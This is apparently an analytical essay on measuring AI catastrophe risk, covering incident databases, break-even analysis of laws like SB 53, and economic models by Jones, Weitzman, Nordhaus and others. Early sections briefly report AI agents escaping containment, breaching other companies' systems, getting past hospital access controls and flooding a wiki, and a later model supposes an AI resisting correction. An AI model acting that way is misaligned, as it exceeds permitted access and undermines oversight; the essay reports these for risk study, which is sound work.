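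Existing databases have similar problems. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes 24 incidents from public documents. Anthropic's published reports on its own models supplied 21 of them, and an OpenAI blog post supplied the other three. A company that publishes more detail will have more entries, so these counts don't measure how often each company's models cause incidents. METR notes that many public descriptions have too little detail to grade easily.

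The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that labels events from news articles as incidents or hazards, so its totals depend partly on what journalists find interesting. AI writes the summaries. The monitor's entry *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) states that agents escaped containment and breached other companies, but also that "no agents left OpenAI's network". Both statements could be true if the agents ran on OpenAI's computers while accessing other companies' systems, but they would lead to quite different scores on a scale of how far an agent got.

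### From a list of incidents to a risk

Researchers need a denominator to turn such lists into rates. The NRC divides by reactor-years. For AI agents, the natural equivalent would be hours of use or number of tasks, preferably broken down by what the agents could access, because an agent with a web browser has more opportunities to cause harm than one without. Companies have not published such figures alongside their incidents. If recorded incidents double while use triples, the rate has fallen by a third, but someone who saw only the list of incidents would think it had risen.

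Researchers also lack a common scale of severity. OpenAI marked two of its four newest cases "critical", but another company could use that word differently or not at all. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed doesn't fully solve this. It sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki fits neither category cleanly.

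The most important missing number is the probability that such an incident leads to a catastrophe. Suppose 19 incidents like OpenAI's happen every year. If each has a one in a million chance of becoming a catastrophe, the formula gives one catastrophe about every 53,000 years. If each has a one in a hundred chance, it gives one about every five years. Two people could accept every fact in the 19 reports and still disagree about the risk by a factor of 10,000.

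A sceptic can point out that the models in the hospital and wallet cases were trying to finish their tasks, and that downloading hospital statistics is many steps away from killing fifty people. Someone more worried can answer that the hospital model got past access controls, that the AI grading its work did not consistently object, and that OpenAI took months to notice most of the incidents. A more dangerous model would have to get past some of the same safeguards. Both have a point, and data on individual steps could narrow their disagreement. A developer could test how often its monitoring catches a misbehaving agent within an hour, much as the fuel company tests its sprinklers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep records such as activity logs and information about an agent's tools. Investigators would need these to work out which safeguards had failed.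 *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries and discusses how to collect reports of near misses as well as actual harms.

In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (November 2026), Burcu Esmer of the Wharton School and Bugra Ozel of the University of Texas argue for a standardised, independently verified system to track AI's harms. Shared definitions would make companies' records comparable, and independent checks would make it harder for a company to keep its count low by not looking for harms. To be used in the precursor formula, the system would also have to include events that harmed nobody, such as a monitor stopping an agent in time.

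Even a complete and honest record would supply only the frequencies in the formula. The NRC could score its first precursors because engineers had finished a risk model of nuclear reactors in 1975, four years before the programme began. Opposing sides in the dispute over AI laws have not agreed on a comparable model of how an AI incident would grow into a catastrophe.

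## Break-even analysis and the proper use of a measured cost

Nobody can yet calculate how much a law like SB 53 lowers the risk of catastrophe, but it is much easier to calculate how much it would have to lower the risk to be worth its cost. This is called break-even analysis, and it is a proper use for an estimate of lost innovation.

### The calculation

If a rule changes the probability of a disaster but not its size, it breaks even when its benefit equals its cost:

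(p₀ − p₁) × L = C

p₀ − p₁ = C / L

Suppose the rule costs $200 million a year, including lost innovation. The table shows how much the rule must reduce the yearly probability of a disaster to break even, and how high that probability must be without the rule if the rule reduces it by a tenth.

| Assumed loss | Required yearly reduction | Required yearly risk if the rule removes a tenth |
|---|---|---|
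| $1 billion | 20 percentage points | 200 percent, which is impossible |
| $1 trillion | 0.02 percentage points | 0.2 percent |
| 330 million lives at $10 million each | about 6 in 100 million | about 6 in 10 million |

The answer depends mainly on the assumed loss. If the only danger were a disaster that just met SB 53's property threshold of $1 billion, the rule would almost certainly be a waste of money. If the danger is the death of everyone in the United States, a very small reduction in risk would justify the rule. The loss in the last row is 3.3 million times the loss in the first, so the required reduction is smaller by the same factor.

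Uncertainty about the cost matters much less. Suppose economists could only narrow the rule's cost to between $50 million and $800 million a year. At a loss of $1 trillion, the required reduction would then be between 0.005 and 0.08 percentage points. Economists would consider that factor of 16 large, but it is small compared with a factor of 3.3 million.

A rule can also break even by reducing the chance of disasters of several sizes. Lowering the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by 2 percentage points is worth $20 million a year. If the rule also lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.018 percentage points, that adds $180 million, and the total of $200 million covers the rule's annual cost.

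### Putting a value on lives

The last row of the table uses the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so economists put the value of a statistical life at $10 million. The figure applies to small risks, not to certain death. According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, American agencies infer the value mainly from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

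A rule that costs $200 million a year costs each American about 61 cents. At $10 million per life, that is a fair price for lowering one's chance of death by 6 in 100 million. But researchers usually study risks of around 1 in 10,000, about 1,650 times larger, and people may not value tiny risks in proportion. Valuing every American's life at $10 million also gives a total of $3.3 quadrillion, which is more than a hundred times what the United States produces in a year, so nobody could pay it. The total still makes sense as a way to value small changes in everyone's risk, which is all a rule like this one provides.

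The cost and the loss should cover the same people. A legislator who counts only costs to Californians should count only the lives of the about 39 million Californians, which raises the required reduction to about 5 in 10 million.

### Official practice

American regulators have used this method for years. Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on how federal agencies should analyse the costs and benefits of regulations, dates from 2003. The Biden administration replaced it in 2023, and President Trump ordered its return in January 2025. Under the 2003 text, agencies should carry out a "threshold" or "break-even" analysis when benefits they can't quantify are likely to be important, working out how small those benefits could be before the rule's net benefit fell to zero. The circular applies to federal agencies, so California's legislature did not have to do this for SB 53.

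The Department of Homeland Security has often used break-even analysis for counter-terrorism rules, because it can estimate what a rule costs airlines or ports but not how likely an attack is. If a screening rule costs $100 million a year and an attack would do $5 billion of damage, the rule must prevent one such attack every 50 years to break even. Someone still has to judge whether that is plausible. An agency can also make almost any rule look worthwhile by assuming an attack would do enough damage.

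Break-even analysis can also count against a policy. In 2011 John Mueller and Mark Stewart, two critics of American security spending, applied it to the increase in that spending since the attacks of September 2001. They concluded that, to break even, the extra spending would have to prevent more than four car bombings a day like the one attempted in Times Square in 2010. This is a strong argument against defending the spending as protection from car bombs, but a weaker one against defending it as protection from a nuclear weapon in a shipping container, since one such attack could do as much damage as thousands of car bombs.

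Researchers can at least study the size of a loss before it happens. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. That exercise could replace a round $1 trillion with estimates for particular scenarios, such as a long failure of a regional power grid. The people who chose the scenarios would still strongly influence the estimates.

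In October 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, in which Brian Jackson and David Frelinger apply break-even logic to AI. They explore what must be true for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs, for events ranging from industrial accidents to human extinction. Using a range is sensible because assuming a single loss would largely determine the answer.

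Mitigation and response need a slightly different formula, since they reduce the size of a disaster and not its probability:

p × (L₀ − L₁) = C

Suppose an emergency system costs $200 million a year and the yearly chance of a disaster, p, is 0.1 percent. To break even, the system must reduce the damage from a disaster by $200 billion. This calculation requires an estimate of p, the number people find hardest to agree on.

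### Jones's model of how much to spend

Break-even analysis tests one rule at a time. The Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to work out how much the United States should spend in total. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers a typical person who divides an income y between consumption, c, and spending to prevent AI from killing everyone, x. The risk of extinction, δ(x), falls as x rises. A person who survives gets the value of the rest of their life, V, which Jones multiplies by a discount factor β because it comes later. The person chooses x to maximise

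u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y

and u(c) is the satisfaction they get from consumption. At the best choice of x, the last dollar does as much good in one use as in the other. This is the first-order condition:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the value of one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the reduction in risk that the dollar could buy, multiplied by the value of surviving. This is the break-even condition for the last dollar spent, whereas the earlier formula gave the condition for a whole rule.

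If s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, x/c equals s/(1 − s). Multiplying both sides of the condition by x and dividing by u′(c)c gives

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × βV / (u′(c)c)

The three factors on the right are the effectiveness of spending, the risk, and the value of life measured in years of consumption. Jones first gives rough values for them:

- η = 0.01, which means that 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its level;
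- δ = 1 percent, over the next two decades;
- 180 for the value of life, because $10 million is about 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000.

The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so he concludes that spending at least 1.8 percent of GDP could be optimal. He regards the 0.01 and the 180 as cautious.

He then builds a fuller version in which spending has diminishing returns and cannot remove all of the risk. In the baseline, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in ten years. Half of that risk is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The best level of spending falls to 8.3 percent of GDP if the initial risk is only 0.5 percent, and to 5.9 percent if only a fifth of the risk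 is removable. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. With a modest weight on them, the best level rises to 29.5 percent.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing values at random from wide ranges, such as zero to 2 percent for the initial risk. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In 65 percent of the simulations it was at least 1 percent, which for the United States is about $310 billion a year. In a third it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is," Jones told Gilson (2026), but he thinks it is far above current spending.

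### Testing the model against its own inputs

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the assumptions behind them. GDP per person is about $85,000, so 15.8 percent of it for ten years is roughly $134,000 each. In return, each person's chance of dying falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The baseline policy therefore costs about four times as much as it is worth.

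The cause seems to be the way the model counts time. Jones shows that the best amount to spend is zero if

ξ × T × WTP < 1

Here ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years of spending, and WTP is the share of one year's GDP that people would pay to remove all of that risk. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending looks well worthwhile. T is in the formula because ten years of spending reduce the risk by more than one year does, but they also cost about ten times as much, and the first-order condition includes the lost consumption only once. If both sides cover ten years, T cancels and the result is 0.3, or about 0.42 without Jones's approximations. Each of the first dollars then buys only 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero.

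The simulations use the same condition, so their average of 8.1 percent is also too high. The rough calculation is easier to correct. It gives a total of $1,000 per person, or 1.8 percent of one year's consumption, which is about 0.1 to 0.2 percent a year if people spread it over ten to twenty years. The same problem affects the abstract of the published chapter, where Jones says that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases he considers.

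His main idea still holds. People who value their lives at $10 million would pay $100,000 to remove a 1 percent chance of dying, so even a modest risk of extinction can justify a lot of spending if the spending reduces that risk. With the other baseline inputs unchanged, the first dollar of spending is worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent, a threshold that a 5 percent risk easily clears.

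Jones also uses the Covid-19 pandemic as a benchmark. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of those at risk, so he thinks a similar sacrifice could make sense for a larger risk. But he acknowledges that there is little reason to think the 4 percent was optimal. People gave it up in an emergency, when they could see the deaths.

### The argument from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

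Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the kind agencies already use for road safety, supports much more prevention of catastrophes than governments now pay for. Some philosophers argue for prevention mainly because extinction would stop an enormous number of future people from ever living. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't base policy on that argument, since it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

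They propose a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and assume that the programme would lower the chance of one this decade by 0.1 percentage points. With a world population below 9 billion, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such an event. The calculation is then

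0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 181,500 expected American lives (they round down slightly)

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The inputs are deliberately unfavourable to the programme. Seven million dollars is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for the value of a life, and 7 percent is the highest discount rate that federal guidance recommended. The calculation also leaves out deaths outside the United States. With the official central value of life, a 3 percent discount rate and their best guess of a 0.5-point reduction, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

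The programme would break even at a reduction of about 0.062 percentage points, since 0.1 × 400/646 ≈ 0.062. Their estimate of the total risk is about 1.85 percent per decade, so the programme would have to remove roughly a thirtieth of it, which doesn't sound demanding. But their support for a reduction of 0.1 points is mostly an appeal to plausibility, which makes the claim easier to picture but gives little reason to believe it. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds, each compatible with the evidence, and say that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them.

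They have better evidence for the part about pandemics. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures in their programme would cost. Pandemics that bad occur about once a century, so history lets us estimate the yearly risk at about 1%, and 0.2 points is a fifth of that. We have no such record for AI. AI also accounts for at most $10 billion of the $400 billion budget, so someone could accept the whole calculation for pandemics and still have no view on AI.

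Both arguments concern public or collective spending, such as on safety research or vaccine stockpiles, and neither evaluates a particular statute. SB 53, by contrast, mostly requires companies to publish and report. Both papers also contain almost nothing about lost innovation. Shulman and Thornley mention that very cautious regulation could deprive people of useful products and cures, but they attribute that loss to a more extreme policy than their own. Jones assumes that AI will be developed anyway, so he leaves out what people would lose if it arrived later. He took up that question in a separate model of the trade-off between growth and extinction risk.

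### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Break-even analysis ends by comparing the reduction in risk that a rule must achieve with the reduction it could plausibly achieve. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can make that comparison. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they say that a probability deserves weight in policy if it comes from past frequencies, as with car accidents, or from a well-tested theory, as with asteroids. Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI have neither basis, so they rest on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think that attaching a number to this judgement makes it look more rigorous than it is. They don't think forecasters' good track records solve this problem, because those records come from questions about fairly common events.

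The published estimates give this argument some support:

- Toby Ord, a philosopher, put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10 percent over a century, while Joseph Carlsmith, another philosopher, put it at more than 10 percent by 2070.
- A 2024 survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which Jones cites, produced a median of 5 or 10 percent depending on the wording of the question, and means above 10 percent.
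- In a forecasting tournament in 2022, the median specialist gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record on other questions, gave 0.38 percent.

Some of these figures cover only extinction, while others include a permanent loss of human control. But different definitions can't explain why specialists and superforecasters differed by a factor of eight on a single question, even after they had months to read each other's arguments. Shulman and Thornley concede that machine learning researchers' answers to an earlier survey about future AI were implausibly sensitive to small changes in wording.

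The usual reply is that people only need to judge whether the risk is above the threshold. If a rule's benefits exceed its costs whenever the risk is above 0.2 percent a year, people who put the risk at 1 percent and at 10 percent can agree to adopt it. In the tournament, for example, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent is about 0.005 percent a year when spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100. With 330 million lives at stake, a rule that costs $200 million a year would break even if it removed one eight-hundredth of that risk. The specialists' estimate makes the rule's benefits eight times as large, but the rule passes the test under both estimates.

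This reply works only when all the estimates lie on the same side of the threshold. At a loss of $1 trillion, a rule that removed a tenth of the risk would pass the break-even test for someone who put the yearly risk at 0.5 percent but fail it for someone who put it at 0.05 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor could also answer that if nobody has good grounds for saying "3 percent", nobody has good grounds for saying "more than 0.2 percent" either. That seems too strong, because people can often rule out very small probabilities without being able to name a figure, much as someone can be sure that a stranger weighs more than 20 kilograms. But it's much harder to be confident that a rule removes an eight-hundredth of a risk than that the risk exists.

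### How much a rule lowers the risk

The effect of a given rule is the weakest input, and estimates of it differ at least as much as estimates of the risk. In Jones's baseline, spending $400 billion would lower the chance of extinction by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, about 22 times Jones's figure, and their best guess is over 100 times his figure. The estimates should differ a little because Shulman and Thornley's programme targets three dangers and covers a somewhat wider class of events than extinction, but they differ mostly because neither paper had measurements to start from.

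Experts have not filled the gap. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026) surveyed 24 American specialists in AI technology and policy about 11 categories of legal and policy measures, over three rounds in early 2025. The specialists were not very optimistic about the feasibility or desirability of most of the categories, and they grew more sceptical from round to round. Their answers don't support the assumption that any reasonable safety law will remove a tenth of the risk. Nor do they show that the measures would fail if governments adopted them, since a measure can be politically hopeless and still effective.

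One way to make the assumption less arbitrary is to break it into steps. A disclosure law prevents a catastrophe only if a company's reports reveal a dangerous practice, someone responds, and the response stops the disaster. Suppose the chances of these, each given the step before, are 20 percent, 30 percent and 10 percent. The law then removes

0.20 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.006

or 0.6 percent of the risk. If it costs $200 million a year and the loss is $1 trillion, the yearly risk must be at least 3.3 percent for the law to break even, compared with 0.2 percent if it removed a tenth. These percentages are invented, but researchers could investigate the individual steps. They could check, for instance, how often outsiders find a serious problem in a company's published safety framework and how often the company then fixes it. A law should also get credit only for what it adds, and several large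 developers were publishing such frameworks before any law required them to.

Critics can also object that a law might raise the risk by slowing work on defensive tools or holding back more careful developers. If the loss is 330 million lives, raising the yearly risk by 6 in 100 million does as much harm as the entire $200 million cost. Supporters who rely on extinction-sized losses can't dismiss this effect as too small to matter, because their own case also depends on a tiny change in risk. They need a reason to think the law lowers the risk on balance.

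### What a measured cost can settle

Some claims about AI laws are only about cost, and a good study can refute them whatever the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a critic says a law will cost $50 billion a year, and a sound study puts the cost between $50 million and $800 million. The critic is wrong, and so is a supporter who says the law costs nothing. If the range were zero to $800 million, the critic would still be wrong, but the supporter might be right. The GDPR research makes it hard to defend the general claim that regulation costs startups nothing.

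A measured cost can also defeat a particular argument for a law. Suppose a supporter claims that the law lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.05 percentage points. That reduction is worth $500 million a year. If the law turns out to cost $800 million a year, the supporter has to find another $300 million of yearly benefits, revise the estimate of the risk, or give up the argument.

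The extra benefits may come from preventing ordinary problems. IFP, an innovation policy think tank, recommends near-term measures on automated AI research that would slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible and have some value even if the main risks prove unlikely. If a rule that costs $200 million a year also prevents $50 million a year of routine damage, preventing catastrophe has to justify only the other $150 million. In a 2026 paper for RAND, Jackson shows how small reductions in everyday losses can matter to a whole country. If AI brings a country $100 billion a year in benefits but causes $102 billion in accidents and disruption, cutting those losses by 5 percent turns a net cost of $2 billion into a net gain of about $3 billion. Jackson uses hypothetical scenarios like this to argue that a country that adopts advanced AI later but manages its risks slightly better could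 overtake the country that got there first.

Cost estimates are most useful for choosing between rules that give equal protection. Suppose two reporting rules make companies disclose the same incidents to the same officials, but one costs $200 million a year and the other $80 million. The cheaper rule is better however likely a catastrophe is and however much damage it would do, because both rules have the same unknown benefit. Critics and supporters of AI regulation could agree on this without settling their other disagreements. A study that compared the two rules' effects on startups would be directly relevant to the decision.

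If the dearer rule gives somewhat more protection, the comparison should concern only the difference. Suppose the $80 million rule lowers the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.03 percentage points and the $200 million rule lowers it by 0.04. The extra $120 million buys 0.01 points, so it is worth paying only if the loss exceeds

$120 million / 0.0001 = $1.2 trillion

If the catastrophe would cause a loss of $1 trillion, the more expensive rule has a net benefit of $200 million a year and the cheaper one $220 million. Someone who checked only whether the more expensive rule broke even would have approved it.

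## Fat tails and the limits of expected-value calculation

Break-even analysis takes the size of the loss as given. If a danger can cause losses of any size, the expected loss is a sum over all the possible sizes, and that sum may be infinite. Suppose a technology has a 10 percent chance each year of causing a $1 billion disaster, and each tenfold increase in size divides the chance by a fixed factor. The table shows what each size adds to the expected yearly loss, in millions of dollars, for three values of that factor.

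| Size of disaster | 20 times rarer at each step | 10 times rarer | 5 times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $10 billion | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| $100 billion | 25 | 100 | 400 |
| $1 trillion | 12.5 | 100 | 800 |
| $10 trillion | 6 | 100 | 1,600 |
| $100 trillion | 3 | 100 | 3,200 |
| Total | 197 | 600 | 6,300 |

The total of the first column never passes $200 million, however many rows one adds. Each further row of the second column adds $100 million to its total, and each row of the third is larger than all the earlier rows together. The second and third columns are power laws with an infinite mean, like the one Cirillo and Taleb saw in the raw record of wars.

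A sum of losses in dollars has to stop at some maximum, because the world has only so much to lose. But where it stops can affect the total more than anything in the data. Leaving out the last row of the third column halves the expected loss, and that row describes a disaster with a yearly probability of about 1 in 31,000, a figure nobody could check against a historical record.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

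Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved that this kind of sum can grow without limit even though people can't lose more than all they have. He called the result the dismal theorem. He compared the present with a future about two centuries away. Here c is future consumption per person, net of climate damage, divided by today's consumption per person, and y = ln c. If consumption halves, y is −0.69, and as consumption approaches zero, y goes to minus infinity.

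The argument starts from ignorance about how widely y could vary. Suppose y follows a bell curve, and someone knows its mean μ but must estimate its scale s from n past observations. Before seeing them, this person gives each value of s a weight proportional to s^−k, where a higher k means more confidence that s is not very large.

The person then averages the bell curve over all the values of s that are still possible, which gives a predictive distribution for y. A bell curve with a known s has a thin tail. The average has a fat one, because even a small chance that s is large makes extreme outcomes much more likely. For very negative y, its density falls only in proportion to

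|y|^−(n + k)

More data make this tail thinner, but no finite amount of data gives it the thin tail of a bell curve.

The next ingredient is utility. Economists often assume that U(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η), where η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Weitzman considers 2 a plausible figure. An extra unit of consumption is then worth c^−η, which equals exp(−ηy) and rises without limit as consumption nears zero. The most that a person would pay today for one extra unit guaranteed in the future is the average of this value:

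price = β × ∫ exp(−ηy) f(y) dy

where β discounts the future and f is the density of y. If s were known, the price would be β × exp(−ημ + η²s²/2), an ordinary finite number. If the person has to learn s from data, the price is infinite, because an exponential eventually outgrows any power of |y|.

The product of the two terms may become large only when consumption is extremely low. If n + k is 10 and η is 2, the product is about 0.002 when consumption has fallen to 0.7 percent of today's level, about 0.05 at 0.005 percent, and about 23,000 at two billionths of today's level. In this example, the price is infinite because of consumption levels at which nobody could be alive.

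Weitzman did not think that anyone should pay an infinite amount. He put a floor under consumption, below which people die, and tied it to λ, which is roughly the value of a statistical life measured in years of consumption. The theorem in its full form is that the price grows without limit as λ does. If η is 2 and a catastrophe that ends all life has probability q, the largest share of consumption worth giving up to avoid it is

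qλ / (1 + qλ)

In Weitzman's own example, q is 0.5 percent and λ is 1,000, and this gives 83 percent. With λ at 100, about the usual estimate for one person's life, the result is 33 percent, and with λ at 10,000 it is 98 percent. Weitzman argues that λ is presumably much higher for a whole civilisation than for one person. Studies of the pay workers accept for dangerous jobs can't show how much higher.

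### Nordhaus's asteroid

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, thought the theorem applied much less widely than Weitzman suggested. *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus 2009) accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters but found the theorem's conditions restrictive. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) criticized its strange assumption about utility, that zero consumption is infinitely bad. Under that assumption, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10 billion, or 1 in 10 followed by a million zeros. Nobody would do this, so Nordhaus proposes treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

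He also shows that a fat tail alone is not enough to produce the result. Suppose the density of c near zero is proportional to c^k, where k now describes the tail directly. Expected utility is then finite as long as η is less than k + 2. If k is 1, it is finite when η is 2.5 and infinitely negative when η is 3.5. Weitzman makes the much stronger assumption that the logarithm of consumption has a fat tail, rather than consumption itself. Nordhaus examined past collapses in consumption and found that their tail did not seem fat enough for the theorem to apply.

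His other objection, which matters more for legislation, is that the theorem describes how bad the future might be but includes no policy. If no available policy could stop the very worst asteroids, the harm they would do is the same under every policy and doesn't affect the comparison. Similarly, a supporter of an AI law can count in its favor only the part of the tail risk that the law would remove.

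### Which criticisms hold up

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorts the criticisms into three groups and finds only one of them convincing.

Critics in the first group say that an infinite price for one guaranteed unit of future consumption is irrelevant to policy. Once society has set aside some amount for the future, consumption can't fall below that amount, so the next unit has a finite price. Millner answers that no climate policy can guarantee anything to the future. If sacrifices today only change the probabilities of future outcomes, the total amount worth paying can be unlimited too.

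A second group doubts that the tail is fat. Weitzman's result depends on the weights he gave to values of s before seeing any data, and other ways of representing ignorance lead to other weights. Millner mentions an exponential prior as one alternative, but the price in the example above would still be infinite, because it rises with exp(η²s²/2), which grows much faster than an exponential prior shrinks. There may also be physical limits on how much the planet can warm by any given date. Millner accepts these points but thinks they don't address the main danger. If consumption would reach zero at some possible temperature, and η is at least 1, any positive probability of reaching that temperature makes expected welfare infinitely negative.

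The criticism that Millner accepts is about utility. He suggests replacing the usual function with

U(c) = ζ × (ν + c/η)^(1−η)

where ζ only sets the sign and scale. When ν is above zero, utility and its slope stay finite even at zero consumption, and the infinite price disappears. In his example, the price falls by a factor of about 100 million as ν rises from 0.001 to 1, and then changes little. With any bounded utility function, sufficiently unlikely events can't change which of two policies is better, which takes care of Nordhaus's asteroid. But how unlikely an event must be before it stops mattering depends on the bound.

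Choosing a bound on welfare for a society is harder than choosing a bound on utility for one person. Millner shows that total welfare can be unbounded even if every individual's utility is bounded, because a tiny number of extremely cautious people can dominate the sum. A catastrophe also changes how many people exist, and the usual formulas either leave this out or handle it badly.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already conceded that the infinity is easy to remove, but argued that removing it leaves a large number whose size depends on exactly how one thins or cuts off the tail. He did not want economists to abandon cost-benefit analysis, and thought they should respect any conclusion that holds under many different assumptions about extremes.

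Both sides seem to be right. The infinity comes from a utility function that few people would defend when consumption is two billionths of today's level. But changing only λ produced finite answers as different as 33, 83 and 98 percent.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among the other dangers that might compare with climate change. He worried less about asteroids because astronomers know their orbits and past collision rates, so n + k is high, whereas it is low for advanced AI. Unlike climate change or asteroids, AI could also make people much richer and longer-lived.

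Jones examined this trade-off before he modelled spending on AI safety. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, first considers an AI that raises consumption by g a year but carries a yearly risk δ of killing everyone. It is worth running until

v(c) = g / δ

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American, v is now about 6, and it rises as people get richer. If g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent, people should keep going until v reaches 10.

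How long that takes depends on γ, Jones's symbol for the curvature that Weitzman calls η. If γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), v rises by 4 only when consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, consumption needs to rise by only 57 percent, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4 percent risk. If δ is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ is 5, so people should not run the AI at all, whether γ is 1 or 2.

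In a second version, the extinction risk comes all at once when people adopt the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
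| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, utility has an upper limit and Americans are already fairly close to it, so even infinite consumption adds little. Longer life adds a lot, because it is measured in the same units as the risk. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year on top of the death rate, so a person can expect the equivalent of 1/0.02 = 50 years of life without the AI and 1/0.015 ≈ 67 years with the AI's lower death rate. Since 50 is a quarter less than 67, the longer life alone makes a 25 percent risk acceptable, and this accounts for most of the figures in those columns.

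Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. When Jones does this by lowering the discount rate, with infinite consumption and γ at 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI does not affect the death rate, but rises from 30.4 to 91.2 percent if AI halves it. Few people would accept a 91 percent risk of extinction for those benefits. Jones notes that his model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction like the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and that many people consider the chance of extinction worse.

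### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, allow for disasters that come later. They consider an AI that does every economically valuable task better than humans, and split the probability of doom into four steps. The AI arrives with probability p₁, takes over major decisions with probability p₂, and has goals that conflict with human survival with probability p₃. If its goals are good at first, there is still a probability p₄ that they go wrong later and the AI resists correction:

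p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

For illustration, if p₁ is 80 percent, p₂ is 50 percent and the other two are 10 percent, the total is 4 + 3.6 = 7.6 percent. Nearly half of that total comes from an AI that seemed safe when it took over.

In the main scenario, AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, and the discount rate is 3 percent. People should then accept up to a 45 percent risk of immediate extinction if utility is logarithmic, but only about a 1 in 100,000 risk if utility has a curvature of 2. If extinction is certain but delayed, AI is worth having if people get at least 42 years first under logarithmic utility, or 379 years with a curvature of 2.

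Jones also used a curvature of 2 and got 4.9 percent, thousands of times more than 1 in 100,000. Faster growth can't explain the gap, since it should make people accept more risk. The gap comes from the level of consumption at which life has no value in each model. Jones set this level at one-seventh of today's consumption to match the value Americans put on a year of life. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times this level. People that far above it already have 99.998 percent of the highest possible utility, so they have almost nothing to gain from AI. It also means that a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If today's consumption were 50 times the level at which life has no value, the same formula would give an acceptable risk of about 1.1 percent.

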